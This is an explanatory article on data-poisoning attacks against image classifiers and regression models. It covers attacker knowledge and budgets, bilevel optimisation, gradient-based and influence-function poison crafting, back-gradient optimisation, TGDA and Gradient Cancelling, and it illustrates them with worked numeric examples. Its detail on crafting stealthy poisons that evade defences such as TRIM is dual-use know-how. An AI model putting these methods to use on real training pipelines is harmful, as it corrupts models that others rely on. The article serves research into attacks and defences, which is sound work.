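# Crafting poisoned training data for neural networks with gradients and generators, and how well the poisons transfer across architectures

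## What a poisoning attack is and what the attacker is assumed to know

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds points to the training set or alters existing ones, and someone else then trains a model on the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, and from evasion, where the attacker changes an input after training. Data poisoning is possible because large training sets come from sources that nobody polices. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Open Images, which has about nine million pictures scraped from the web, more than anyone can properly vet.

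Most of the research deals with image classifiers that learn by supervised training. The training set pairs each image x with a label y. The network's output depends on its weights θ, a long list of adjustable numbers, and a loss function ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how badly the network does on one pair: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss, ∇θ ℓ, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training starts from random weights and takes many small steps against the gradient, averaged over a batch of examples, with a step size η:

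θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇θ ℓ(x, y; θ) over the batch)

Training treats a poison, meaning a training point that the attacker has added or altered, the same as every other point. Each batch that contains a poison therefore moves the weights slightly in a direction that the attacker has partly influenced. The finished model (the victim) has weights fitted to both the clean data and the poisons, so its boundary between two classes can differ from the one it would have learned from clean data alone. Putting wrong labels on randomly chosen images already shifts the boundary somewhat, but an attacker who can compute which alteration moves it furthest can shift it much more with the same number of points.

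### The first poisons computed by gradient

Poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. The idea of following a gradient to the most harmful training point goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Only the training points on or inside that margin, or on the wrong side of it, affect where the boundary lies.

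Their attacker copies a point from one class, gives it the other class's label, and trains the support vector machine with this point included. The attacker then measures the loss on a separate validation set and computes how it would change if the poison moved slightly. The attacker moves the poison a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, retrains, and repeats the process until the loss stops rising. The derivative is hard to compute because moving the poison also moves the trained boundary, but an exact formula exists for support vector machines. The trained solution satisfies a set of equations that must still hold after the poison moves slightly, and solving for the change in the solution gives the derivative. The formula holds only while no training point enters or leaves the set that determines the boundary, so the steps have to be very small.

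Biggio and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with 100 training images and two digits to tell apart. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poison began as an ordinary mislabelled digit, which did far less harm on its own, so most of the damage came from the gradient steps. One poison is a 7 labelled as a 1, and its lower stroke straightens over the steps until the digit looks rather like a 1. The training sets were tiny, and the results varied a good deal between runs. The attacker also had the advantages of knowing all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, and of choosing the poison's label.

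### Three goals

That first attack was an accuracy-degrading attack. The attacker wants the victim model to do worse on test data in general and does not care which inputs it gets wrong. This type of attack is also called availability, indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the victim model to misclassify one or a few specific test inputs, usually as a particular class, without modifying those inputs. For example, someone who wants a rival's harmless app flagged as malware cannot alter the app, because it belongs to the rival. The attacker also wants the model to keep working on other inputs, since a visible decline in performance invites an investigation. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) measures this by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's, and counts an attack as a failure if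 the ratio falls too low.

A backdoor attack makes the victim model err on any input that carries a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured patch in one corner. The attacker must control some of the training data and also put the trigger on the test input. Many backdoors require almost no computation. In BadNets, a well-known attack from 2017, the attacker stamps a fixed pattern on some training images and changes their labels. Backdoors are relevant to the study of crafted poisons only when gradients determine what the poisoned images look like.

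### The bilevel problem

All three goals fit one mathematical form, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, set out in full. Write D for the clean training data, P(δ) for the poisons after the attacker has applied a perturbation δ to them, and Δ for the perturbations that the attacker may use. The attacker's task is then:

maximise A(θ\*(δ)) over all δ in Δ,

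where θ\*(δ) minimises the training loss on D ∪ P(δ) over all θ.

A is the attacker's objective, and it depends on δ only through the trained weights. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the result of another optimisation, here the victim's training. In an accuracy-degrading attack, A is the loss on clean validation data. In a targeted attack, A is high when the victim gives the target the label the attacker wants. Cinà and colleagues add a term that rewards accuracy on everything else. In a backdoor attack, the targets are validation images with the trigger added.

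The accuracy-degrading version is the more awkward of these because the victim minimises error on the same kind of data on which the attacker wants to maximise it. A targeted attack conflicts less with training, since the victim can fit nearly everything well and still get one image wrong.

For a support vector machine trained on a hundred digits, the inner problem takes little computation. It is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. For deep networks, the inner problem takes a lot of computation and isn't convex, and their training also involves randomness.

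Checking how well one candidate set of poisons works requires training a network. In the benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built, a victim network trains for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, in batches of 128. That comes to about 78,000 weight updates. Computing an exact derivative of the final weights with respect to a poison's pixels would require backpropagating through all of them.

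The inner problem is also non-convex. Many sets of weights give a network low training loss, and the poisons partly determine which set training reaches. But the equations used to find the derivative for the support vector machine describe only small movements around a single minimum. Influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training point changed, depend on the same kind of local reasoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing Basu and colleagues (2021), that these estimates become unreliable on deep networks for this reason.

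The initial weights and the order of the batches are also random, and most training pipelines apply random augmentation, such as crops and flips, so the network sees a slightly different version of an image each time. The attacker therefore cannot aim at one θ\*. A poison tuned closely to a single training run may do nothing in the next, so the attacker needs poisons that work well on average over future runs. Practical attacks on deep networks all approximate the problem in some way, by shortening the inner training, by replacing A with something easier to compute, or by training a second network to produce the poisons.

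### What the attacker knows

How well any approximation can work depends on what the attacker knows. The victim's architecture matters, as do its weights if the victim starts from a pretrained model that the attacker can also download. The initial weights of a fresh training run, the rest of the training data, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and the augmentation also matter, and papers have often set these in the attacker's favour without saying so. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-examined four well-known attacks and found that two had been tested only on victims pretrained with the Adam optimiser. Victims trained with stochastic gradient descent, which is more usual for image networks, were significantly harder to poison.

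Targeted attacks also assume that the attacker knows the exact target image. In the same study, feature collision, an attack whose poisons imitate the target inside the network's internal representation, succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting. When the target image was flipped left to right after the poisons were crafted, success fell to 7%. This is a serious restriction for physical objects, because someone who hopes to hide a particular car from a camera does not know in advance which photograph the camera will take.

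The usual terms for how much an attacker knows are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but their meanings vary. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to query the model. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Zhao and colleagues use similar definitions. Experiments tend to give black-box attackers more knowledge than these definitions do. Cinà and colleagues point out that most black-box poisoning relies on a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns and uses in place of the victim to craft poisons, and so assumes that the attacker can train it on data similar to the victim's. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, "black-box"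 means that the victim has a different architecture from the surrogate, but the attacker still has the clean images that become poisons and knows the target.

For studying how poisons transfer across architectures, it is most useful to define white-box, black-box and grey-box narrowly, by what the attacker knows of the victim's architecture and weights. A white-box attacker knows both, a black-box attacker knows neither, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Any other assumptions about the attacker need to be stated separately. Even these narrow definitions fit poorly when the victim trains from random weights, because its final weights do not exist while the attacker is crafting the poisons. The attacker can know at most the training recipe.

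Suciu and colleagues thought the three boxes too rigid and proposed a framework with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

| Dimension | What it records | A case where the attacker falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Features | the input features that the attacker can read | a malware detector uses undisclosed reputation scores |
| Algorithm | the learning algorithm that the attacker crafts poisons with, in place of the victim's | the vendor keeps its network design secret |
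| Instances | the labelled training examples that the attacker holds | the training data comes from customers' machines |
| Leverage | the features that the attacker can modify | a watermark covers part of each image |

Their example of a commercial malware detector shows why a single label, such as white-box or black-box, can't fully describe what an attacker knows. The detector's architecture may be public while its training data is proprietary, and it may combine features that anyone can extract with others that the vendor never discloses. The attacker would then have nearly white-box knowledge of the architecture but nearly black-box knowledge of the data.

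The framework also broadens the idea of transfer, which is a poison's success on a victim that differs from the surrogate. The two can differ along any of these dimensions, although most earlier work had varied only the algorithm, according to the FAIL paper. Each kind of difference misleads the attacker in its own way. For example, a surrogate trained on too few instances misses parts of the data that the victim has learned from, so a poison that exploits those gaps works better on the surrogate than on the victim. Transfer between architectures belongs to the algorithm dimension. A fair test of it would hold the other three dimensions fixed and report the optimiser and the augmentation, which FAIL counts as part of the algorithm.

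### What the attacker may change

The first limit is that the attacker may not control the labels. Biggio and colleagues named their method's need for this control as an important practical weakness. Anyone can send messages to a spam filter, but its users decide which ones are spam. Similarly, someone who submits a program to an antivirus company doesn't decide how it is labelled. A clean-label attack works within this limit by using only poisons whose labels a human checker would accept, so a poison labelled "cat" has to look like a cat.

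In practice, researchers limit how far a poisoned image can differ from the original by setting a perturbation bound ε, the most that any pixel value may change (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and common bounds are 8/255 and 16/255. At 8/255, no value changes by more than about 3% of the full range. Some attacks described as "clean-label" have nevertheless produced visibly altered images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced feature collision, which in its original form penalises large changes but sets no hard bound, the resulting "cat" was unrecognisable. Convex polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target's internal representation with those of several poisons, allowed changes of 25.5/255 and produced visibly noisy aeroplanes. All the attacks they tested at 8/255 became weaker.

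The budget, finally, is the share or number of training points that the attacker may alter. A real attacker pays for these points. Suciu and colleagues, for example, mention the cost of running a network of bots to post fake tweets. Papers mostly state the budget as a percentage, but the percentage alone doesn't determine how well an attack works. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share of poisons at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, and which of two attacks did better depended on the size. A description of the budget therefore needs both the share and the count. Some accuracy-degrading attacks alter most or all of the training set by a small ε, which requires very different access from inserting a few dozen images.

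### Three training regimes

How the victim trains on the poisoned data matters as much as anything on the attacker's side. A classifier network consists of a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a last layer, which turns the features into a class. In last-layer fine-tuning, the victim freezes a pretrained φ and trains only the last layer on the new data. In full fine-tuning, the victim starts from the same pretrained network but updates every layer. In from-scratch training, the victim starts with random weights in every layer.

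Last-layer fine-tuning is the easiest to attack, because most of the bilevel problem disappears. If the attacker has φ, they can compute φ(x + δ) before the victim trains, and it will stay fixed throughout training. The victim trains only a linear classifier with a convex loss, much like the support vector machine of 2012. If a poison's features coincide with the target's, a last layer that learns the poison's label will almost certainly give the target the same label. Full fine-tuning makes this less reliable, since the features drift during training. In from-scratch training, the victim's features do not exist yet when the attacker crafts the poison, and two images that coincide in the surrogate's representation may end up far apart in the victim's.

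The 2021 benchmark results from Schwarzschild and colleagues broadly agree with this. On TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs, they gave the attacker a VGG16 network and 250 poisons at 8/255. Feature collision succeeded in 49% of trials when the victim fine-tuned only the last layer of that same network, and in 4% when the victim trained a VGG16 from scratch. Convex polytope fell from 14% to 0%, and Bullseye Polytope, a refinement that places the target at the centre of the poisons' features, fell from 100% to 44%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the victims trained from scratch had twice as much data to dilute the same number of poisons, and the researchers could run only 25 trials on them. The 44% also shows that poisons built around a frozen feature extractor can sometimes work against a network trained from scratch.

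## Computing how one training point changes the victim's error

The bilevel problem depends on how a poison affects the weights that training will produce. If training consisted of a single update, this effect could be calculated exactly in a few lines. Methods for longer training runs either extend that calculation or avoid it.

### One training step

Suppose a model with weights θ takes one step on the poison (x, y) alone. Its new weights are

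θ′ = θ − η ∇θ ℓ(x, y; θ).

The attacker wants to raise A(θ′), the loss of the new weights on clean validation data. Changing x changes the poison's gradient, the gradient changes θ′, and θ′ changes A. The chain rule multiplies these rates of change together:

dA/dx = ∇θ A(θ′) · (−η) · ∇x∇θ ℓ(x, y; θ).

∇θ A(θ′) is the validation gradient, the rate at which validation loss rises as each of the new weights increases. ∇x∇θ ℓ is the mixed second derivative of the poison's loss, which measures how the gradient for each weight changes as each pixel changes. For p weights and d pixels, it is a table of p × d numbers. The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient. An attacker following the formula changes the pixels so that the poison's gradient points more directly against the validation gradient. A training step on the poison then moves the weights in the direction that raises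 validation loss.

A model with one weight w, which predicts wx for an input x, illustrates this. The loss is ½(wx − y)², the starting weight is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The model initially fits the validation point (1, 1) perfectly, so validation loss starts at zero. The poison is the point (2, −1).

- The poison's gradient is (wx − y)x = 3 × 2 = 6, so the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4.
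- The validation loss is now ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18, and its gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.
- The mixed second derivative is 2wx − y = 5.
- The derivative of the validation loss with respect to the poison's x is −0.6 × −0.1 × 5 = 0.3.

The attacker should therefore increase x. At x = 3, the poison's gradient is 12, the new weight is −0.2, and the loss is 0.72. If the slope had stayed the same from x = 2 to x = 3, the loss would have risen by only 0.3, to 0.48.

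The forecast is too low because it treats two curves as straight lines. The poison's gradient, (wx − y)x, contains x², so the weight moves by 0.6 instead of the 0.5 implied by the slope at x = 2. The validation loss is also quadratic and gets steeper as the weight moves away from 1. Even if the weight had moved by only 0.5, to −0.1, the loss would have been 0.605. The derivative rises from 0.3 at x = 2 to 0.84 at x = 3. The forecast is good for a small move. At x = 2.1, it gives 0.21, and the true loss is 0.212. Attackers therefore take small steps and recompute the derivative after each one.

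### The direct gradient method

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, derived this one-step chain rule for neural networks and then chose not to use it. They thought the mixed second derivative too hard to obtain by a formula or by anything resembling backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's ordinary gradients layer by layer. Their direct gradient method measures the effect of each pixel by trial instead. The attacker knows the network's structure and exact weights, and proceeds as follows:

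1. Take a normal training image and give it a wrong label.
2. Update the network once on this poison and record the total loss on a group of normal images.
3. Add a small amount to one input coordinate, inject the altered poison, and measure the loss again. The change in loss divided by the amount added estimates the derivative for that coordinate. Repeat for every coordinate.
4. Move each coordinate by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the derivative.
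5. Return to step 2 until the loss barely changes.

Yang and colleagues found that the loss rose much more slowly when they started from random noise than from a mislabelled image. A larger group of normal images made progress steadier, but each trial took longer.

Step 3 takes most of the computing time. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the attacker needs 784 trials to move one poison one step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, counting the three colours separately, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Each trial also takes longer on a larger network. Yang and colleagues' main proposal for addressing this problem was a generator network that produces poisons much faster.

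The mixed derivative turned out to be much easier to compute than they thought. Automatic differentiation software records the arithmetic of a calculation and applies the chain rule to it, so it can differentiate a gradient just as it differentiates a loss. The attacker doesn't need to build the whole p × d table. They hold the validation gradient fixed, take its dot product with the poison's gradient, and differentiate the result with respect to all the pixels in one extra backward pass. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, computed a product with the same mixed derivative that year, using standard software that requires the user to supply only the loss.

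The attacker can also use a finite difference, provided they shift the weights rather than the pixels. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) compute the gradient of the poison's loss with respect to its pixels, shift all the weights by a small multiple of the chosen vector, compute the gradient again, and divide the difference by that multiple. This takes two gradient computations, however many pixels the image has. In the one-weight example, the gradient with respect to x is (wx − y)w = 3. Shifting w by 0.01 × −0.6 changes it to 2.970, and dividing the difference by 0.01 gives about −3, which is the product of −0.6 and 5. Multiplying by −0.1 recovers the derivative of 0.3.

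A one-step derivative describes a victim that takes one step on the poison alone. On MNIST, one update on a mislabelled digit, before any optimisation of its pixels, cut the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' small network from about 97% to about 70%. A single point has far less influence in ordinary training, because in a batch of 128 its gradient has a weight of 1/128 in the average, and thousands of updates on clean data may follow. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining of a larger network could weaken the attack.

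### Differentiating at the end of training

At the opposite extreme, the one-weight model trains to convergence, where the loss can fall no further. If it trains on a clean point (1, 1) and a poison (x, −1), its final weight is (1 − x)/(1 + x²). This weight is −0.2 at both x = 2 and x = 3, so the validation loss is 0.72 in both cases. Moving the poison from 2 to 3 therefore makes no difference to a fully trained victim, although it quadrupled the damage after one step. A poison further out has more influence on the fitted line, but it pulls that line towards a flatter slope, and here the two effects happen to cancel.

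Implicit differentiation, the method that Biggio and colleagues used on the support vector machine, finds the right slope for this case without following the training run. Write L for the total training loss, including the poison, and θ\* for the weights that minimise it. The gradient ∇θ L is zero at θ\* and must stay zero when the poison moves, which gives

∇x∇θ L + H · dθ\*/dx = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Solving for dθ\*/dx and applying the chain rule gives

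dA/dx = −∇θ A(θ\*) · H⁻¹ · ∇x∇θ L.

This is the one-step formula with the inverse Hessian in place of the learning rate. The poison moves the weights only a little where the training loss curves sharply, because the other training points hold them in place, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. In the example at x = 2, the validation gradient is −1.2, H is 5 and the mixed derivative is 0.2, so the slope is 0.048, compared with 0.3 after a single step.

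Later attacks on other convex models used the same method. It is difficult to apply to large networks because the Hessian of a network with p weights has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A small convolutional network with 450,000 weights would have a Hessian of about 200 billion entries. The attacker can avoid building the Hessian by solving H v = ∇θ A for the vector v with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector. Computing each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

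The formula is valid only at a minimum of the training loss. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that training always stops at some finite precision, and that the computed derivative can be inaccurate if training stops too early. The attacker must also retrain the model to high precision every time the poison point changes. The paper concludes that the method is impractical for deep networks, because people often stop training them well before the gradient vanishes.

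### Influence functions

Koh and Liang reached the same derivative from a different direction. An influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, gives the rate at which a fitted model changes as one data point gains slightly more weight in the training loss. To model an alteration, they shift weight from the original point z to its altered version z′. With n training points and H now the Hessian of the average loss, the estimated change in the weights is

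−(1/n) · H⁻¹ · (∇θ ℓ(z′) − ∇θ ℓ(z)).

For small changes to the pixels, this reduces to the implicit derivative, and Koh and Liang call their attack mathematically equivalent to that of Biggio and colleagues. The more general form also covers larger changes, such as swapping a label or a word, but Koh and Liang did not test such attacks.

The calculation also shows which of thousands of training images would be most worth altering. The attacker solves once for the product of the inverse Hessian and the target's gradient, then combines the result with the gradient of each training point in turn. To save time, Koh and Liang estimated this product from randomly sampled training points, and on MNIST they got accurate values without going through all 55,000 digits.

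The theory requires a strictly convex training loss and weights that minimise it exactly. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang added a damping term, which makes the Hessian behave as if the loss were convex, and tested the estimates on a convolutional network that had not converged. They removed training points one at a time, retrained, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 weights, and retraining started from the already trained weights, so it was more likely to stay near the same solution than a victim trained from scratch.

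Their attack avoided most of these problems by fine-tuning only the victim's last layer. The victim was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, fine-tuned on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, Koh and Liang tried to flip the prediction by altering one training image, taking up to 100 small steps and retraining the last layer after each one. They succeeded for 335 (57%). Altering two training images raised this to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one prediction. In another test, a single altered image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

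Koh and Liang required the perturbations to be so small that every altered pixel rounded to the same 8-bit value as the original. Saving the poison as an ordinary image file would erase the attack, so the attacker would have to control the unrounded numbers that the network receives. Inside the network, however, the poison's features moved about as far as the average distance between a training image's features and the centre of its class. Koh and Liang also found that ambiguous images made good poisons. Their example, which contained both a dog and a fish, was the training image on which the model was least confident. They expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

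Most attackers alter a group of points at once, and influence estimates are less reliable for groups. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) note that removing a group can change the weights considerably, which makes a first-order estimate inaccurate. For example, the estimate might predict a loss of 0.48 when the actual loss is 0.72. They added second-order terms, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the results of retraining.

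### Going back through the training run

Between a single step and full convergence lies the run that the victim actually carries out, with T updates from some starting weights. The chain rule applies to this run as well, and nothing in it requires a minimum or a convex loss. The attacker trains the model, computes the validation gradient at the final weights, and calls it v. Then the attacker works backwards through the updates. For each one,

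- add v · (−η) · ∇x∇θ ℓ, the one-step formula, to a running total;
- replace v with v − ηHv, which converts it from a gradient with respect to the weights after the update into a gradient with respect to the weights before it.

When the calculation reaches the first update, the total is the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the poison through the entire training run. Later papers call such a derivative a metagradient or hypergradient.

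Two updates on the poison (2, −1) take the example's weight from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.04, where the validation gradient v is −0.96. The mixed derivative at a weight of 0.4 is 2.6, so the second update contributes −0.96 × −0.1 × 2.6 = 0.25. The curvature of the poison's loss is 4, so going back through that update multiplies v by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, which gives −0.576. The mixed derivative at the starting weight of 1 is 5, so the first update contributes −0.576 × −0.1 × 5 = 0.288, and the total is 0.54.

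The calculation needs the weights from before every update. Storing them all for a network with 450,000 weights and 78,000 updates would mean keeping about 35 billion numbers in memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this with back-gradient optimisation, a method adapted from research on tuning hyperparameters. It keeps only the final weights and reconstructs the earlier ones by running gradient descent in reverse, adding back each step that training subtracted. The computation time is proportional to T, but the memory needed for weights no longer depends on T. They also shortened the inner training, to between 60 and 200 updates in the experiments where they report the number.

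The reversal assumes that the attacker can retrace each update. The printed algorithm does this only approximately, because it uses the gradient at the later weights, while training used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the example, going back from 0.4 this way gives 0.76 instead of 1. Smaller learning rates make the approximation more accurate. REPLAY, an algorithm from 2025, avoids the problem by saving the weights at some training steps and rerunning the steps in between.

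Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked small models trained on 100 points, crafting up to 20 poisons one at a time. On a set of spam and ordinary emails, poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units to 25%. On a set of ransomware and harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

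Their test on a deep network was much less successful. The victim was a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisons raised its error slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Under the same conditions, poisons crafted against logistic regression, a linear classifier, raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it only to 2.1%.

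Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient when the share of poisons is very small. Their experiment can't establish this, because it covered only five random splits of the data, and the attack may instead have failed because the optimisation was weak. The poisons for the deep network looked the same as the digits they started from, so the gradient steps had changed very little. Crafting poisons one at a time also limits how well they can work together, and it takes a lot of computing power. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, single out this computing power as the method's drawback.

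### A recent use in regression

Differentiating through training has since proved useful for attacking smaller models. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) applied it to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price or a loan's interest rate. Regression labels are also numbers, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust the labels as well as the inputs. They optimised the poisons in batches and differentiated through 30 to 100 training steps.

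Their attacker also tries to avoid detection. The attacker maximizes α times the validation loss minus (1 − α) times a measure of how conspicuous the poisons are. This measure is lowest for points that differ from the clean model's predictions by about one standard deviation of the ordinary error. Such points look like normal noise but can still pull the model to one side. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and the poisons become outliers. At α = 0.1, the attacker cares mostly about stealth.

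The outliers did the most harm when there was no defence, but adding one changed the comparison. TRIM, for example, repeatedly refits the model to the training points with the smallest errors and discards the rest. It works against a small number of outliers, but stealthy poisons also have small errors, so TRIM may keep them and discard clean points. At α = 0.1, most of the defences that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested left the model worse than no defence did. This held for linear models and broadly for small neural networks.

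These experiments favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the training data and the model, though not of the defence, and controlled up to 45% of the training points. The researchers set the defences that need a fixed removal quota to discard 40% of the data, however much of it was poisoned. When few points were poisoned, some of the damage may therefore have come from discarding clean data.

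The victims trained for exactly as many steps as the attacker had differentiated through, so the derivative covered their entire training. The models were small enough to make this computation practical. The network for the loan data had about 3,100 weights and trained for only 90 updates.

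## Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy with a small share of poisons

In the experiments so far, the attacks that did serious damage targeted small models and often controlled a large share of the training data. A deep network with tens of thousands of training images is much harder to degrade when the attacker controls only 2 or 3% of them, because nearly all of each batch's average gradient comes from clean images. With 3 poisons for every 100 clean images, the poisons' average gradient must point opposite to the clean images' average gradient and be about 33 times as large just to cancel the clean images' contribution.

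Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested earlier attacks on the whole of MNIST, adding poisons numbering 3% of the training set. When the poisons were digits with wrong labels, a small convolutional network lost 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Even with as many wrongly labelled digits as clean ones, it lost only 0.07 points. Back-gradient optimisation, which crafts poisons one at a time, lowered accuracy by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. An attack designed to raise the loss on the training data itself made the network 0.42 points more accurate.

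Lu and colleagues also enlarged the training set while keeping the share of poisons at 3%, and both attacks they tested this way became weaker. The same share of poisons would therefore probably lower accuracy less on a full dataset than on 100 or 1,000 training images.

### A game between attacker and victim

In 2022, Lu and colleagues proposed an attack that treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poisons, and the victim follows by training on them. This is the same as the bilevel problem, but framing it as a game led them to a different algorithm, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA).

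The attacker starts with a copy of the victim's model that is fully trained on clean data. The attacker trains this copy for 20 ordinary steps on the clean data and the current poisons, then uses conjugate gradients to estimate the implicit derivative and moves the poisons one step along it. The attacker repeats this cycle without waiting for the copy to converge, so the derivative is only approximate, but each update to the poisons takes far less time than retraining would.

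The attacker also uses a neural network, which takes a training image with its label and outputs an altered image. The attacker adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels directly, so it can produce thousands of poisons at once, and the crafting time doesn't depend on the budget. Lu and colleagues first train the network to reproduce its input, so the attack begins with images that look normal. They set no hard limit on the perturbation, but the poisons crafted against neural networks keep their correct labels and look much like the originals.

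On CIFAR-10, poisons numbering 3% of the training set lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%, a drop of 5.54 points that exceeds the 3% budget. On MNIST, the convolutional network lost only 1.11 points, which is less than the budget but far more than the earlier attacks had achieved. Raising the budget helped only modestly, and ResNet-18 lost about 17 points when there were as many poisons as clean images. Lu and colleagues had hoped for a drop much larger than the share of poisons, which attackers can achieve in simpler statistical problems.

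Most of the damage came from anticipating how training on the poisons would change the victim. When the attacker's copy of a fully connected network never trained on the poisons during crafting, the real victim's accuracy fell by 0.02 points instead of 1.50. The attack also takes a lot of computing time. Against ResNet-18, it took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, even after Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and attacked each one separately.

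They also tested how well the MNIST poisons transfer. Poisons crafted on the convolutional network worked on simpler victims: the fully connected network lost 1.47 points of accuracy, nearly as much as from poisons made for it, and logistic regression lost 3.22, slightly more than from its own. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with poisons crafted on logistic regression lowering the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. All these drops are small, and the three models are simple, so the pattern may not hold for modern image networks.

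### Choosing the bad weights first

A year later, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), the same researchers asked whether poisoning was weak because attackers optimised badly or because something about training prevents it from working. They compared poisoning with an attack that overwrites the trained weights directly. TGDA had changed the weights of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their original size, yet accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. A direct change of 50%, in a deliberately chosen direction, could lower accuracy by almost 25 points. Very bad weights therefore lie close to good ones, but it is difficult to make the victim's training reach them.

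Their attack, Gradient Cancelling, starts from the bad weights and works backwards to the data:

1. Take the weights of a clean model and move them a limited distance in directions that raise its loss. The result is a set of target weights w that performs poorly.
2. Compute the average gradient of the clean data at w. It isn't zero, because training on clean data would move the model away from w.
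3. Take some random clean images, keep their labels, and change their pixels until their gradients cancel that of the clean data.

If r is the number of poisons per clean training point, the third step minimises

½ ‖ g_clean(w) + r · g_poison(w) ‖²,

where each g is an average gradient at w. When the sum is zero, gradient descent that reaches w has no reason to leave. The attacker keeps w fixed throughout, so they don't have to train a model while crafting the poisons. Each step needs only the mixed second derivative that also appears in the one-step calculation.

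For example, suppose the attacker wants the one-weight model from earlier to end at a weight of −0.2, and there is one clean point, (1, 1). The clean point's gradient at that weight is (−0.2 − 1) × 1 = −1.2. A poison at (2, −1) has the gradient (−0.4 + 1) × 2 = 1.2, so the two gradients cancel. Training on these two points ends at −0.2, as before, but this time the attacker has found the poison without training the model.

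Because a deep network's loss isn't convex, a zero gradient at w doesn't guarantee that training from random weights will end there. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained every victim from scratch to measure the damage.

#### How many poisons the target weights require

With the squared loss used in regression, a single poison can pull on the model arbitrarily hard if it lies far enough away. Classification losses limit this pull. In a two-class logistic regression where the clean data pulls the target weights w back towards zero with strength c (the inner product of w with the clean gradient), only poisons that w already classifies correctly push the other way. Moving such a poison further from the boundary increases its leverage but also makes the model more confident about it, which shrinks its gradient. Each poison's push can't exceed about 0.28, so the attacker needs at least c/0.28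 poisons per clean point to make w the end point of training.

The same reasoning applied to a deep network's last layer gives a minimum number of poisons, although using that many doesn't guarantee success. For the target weights that Lu and colleagues used with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two-class formula gives 129 poisons per 100 clean images. They found this formula more informative in practice than the strict bound for ten classes, which is about a quarter as high. Even the strict bound is roughly ten times a 3% budget.

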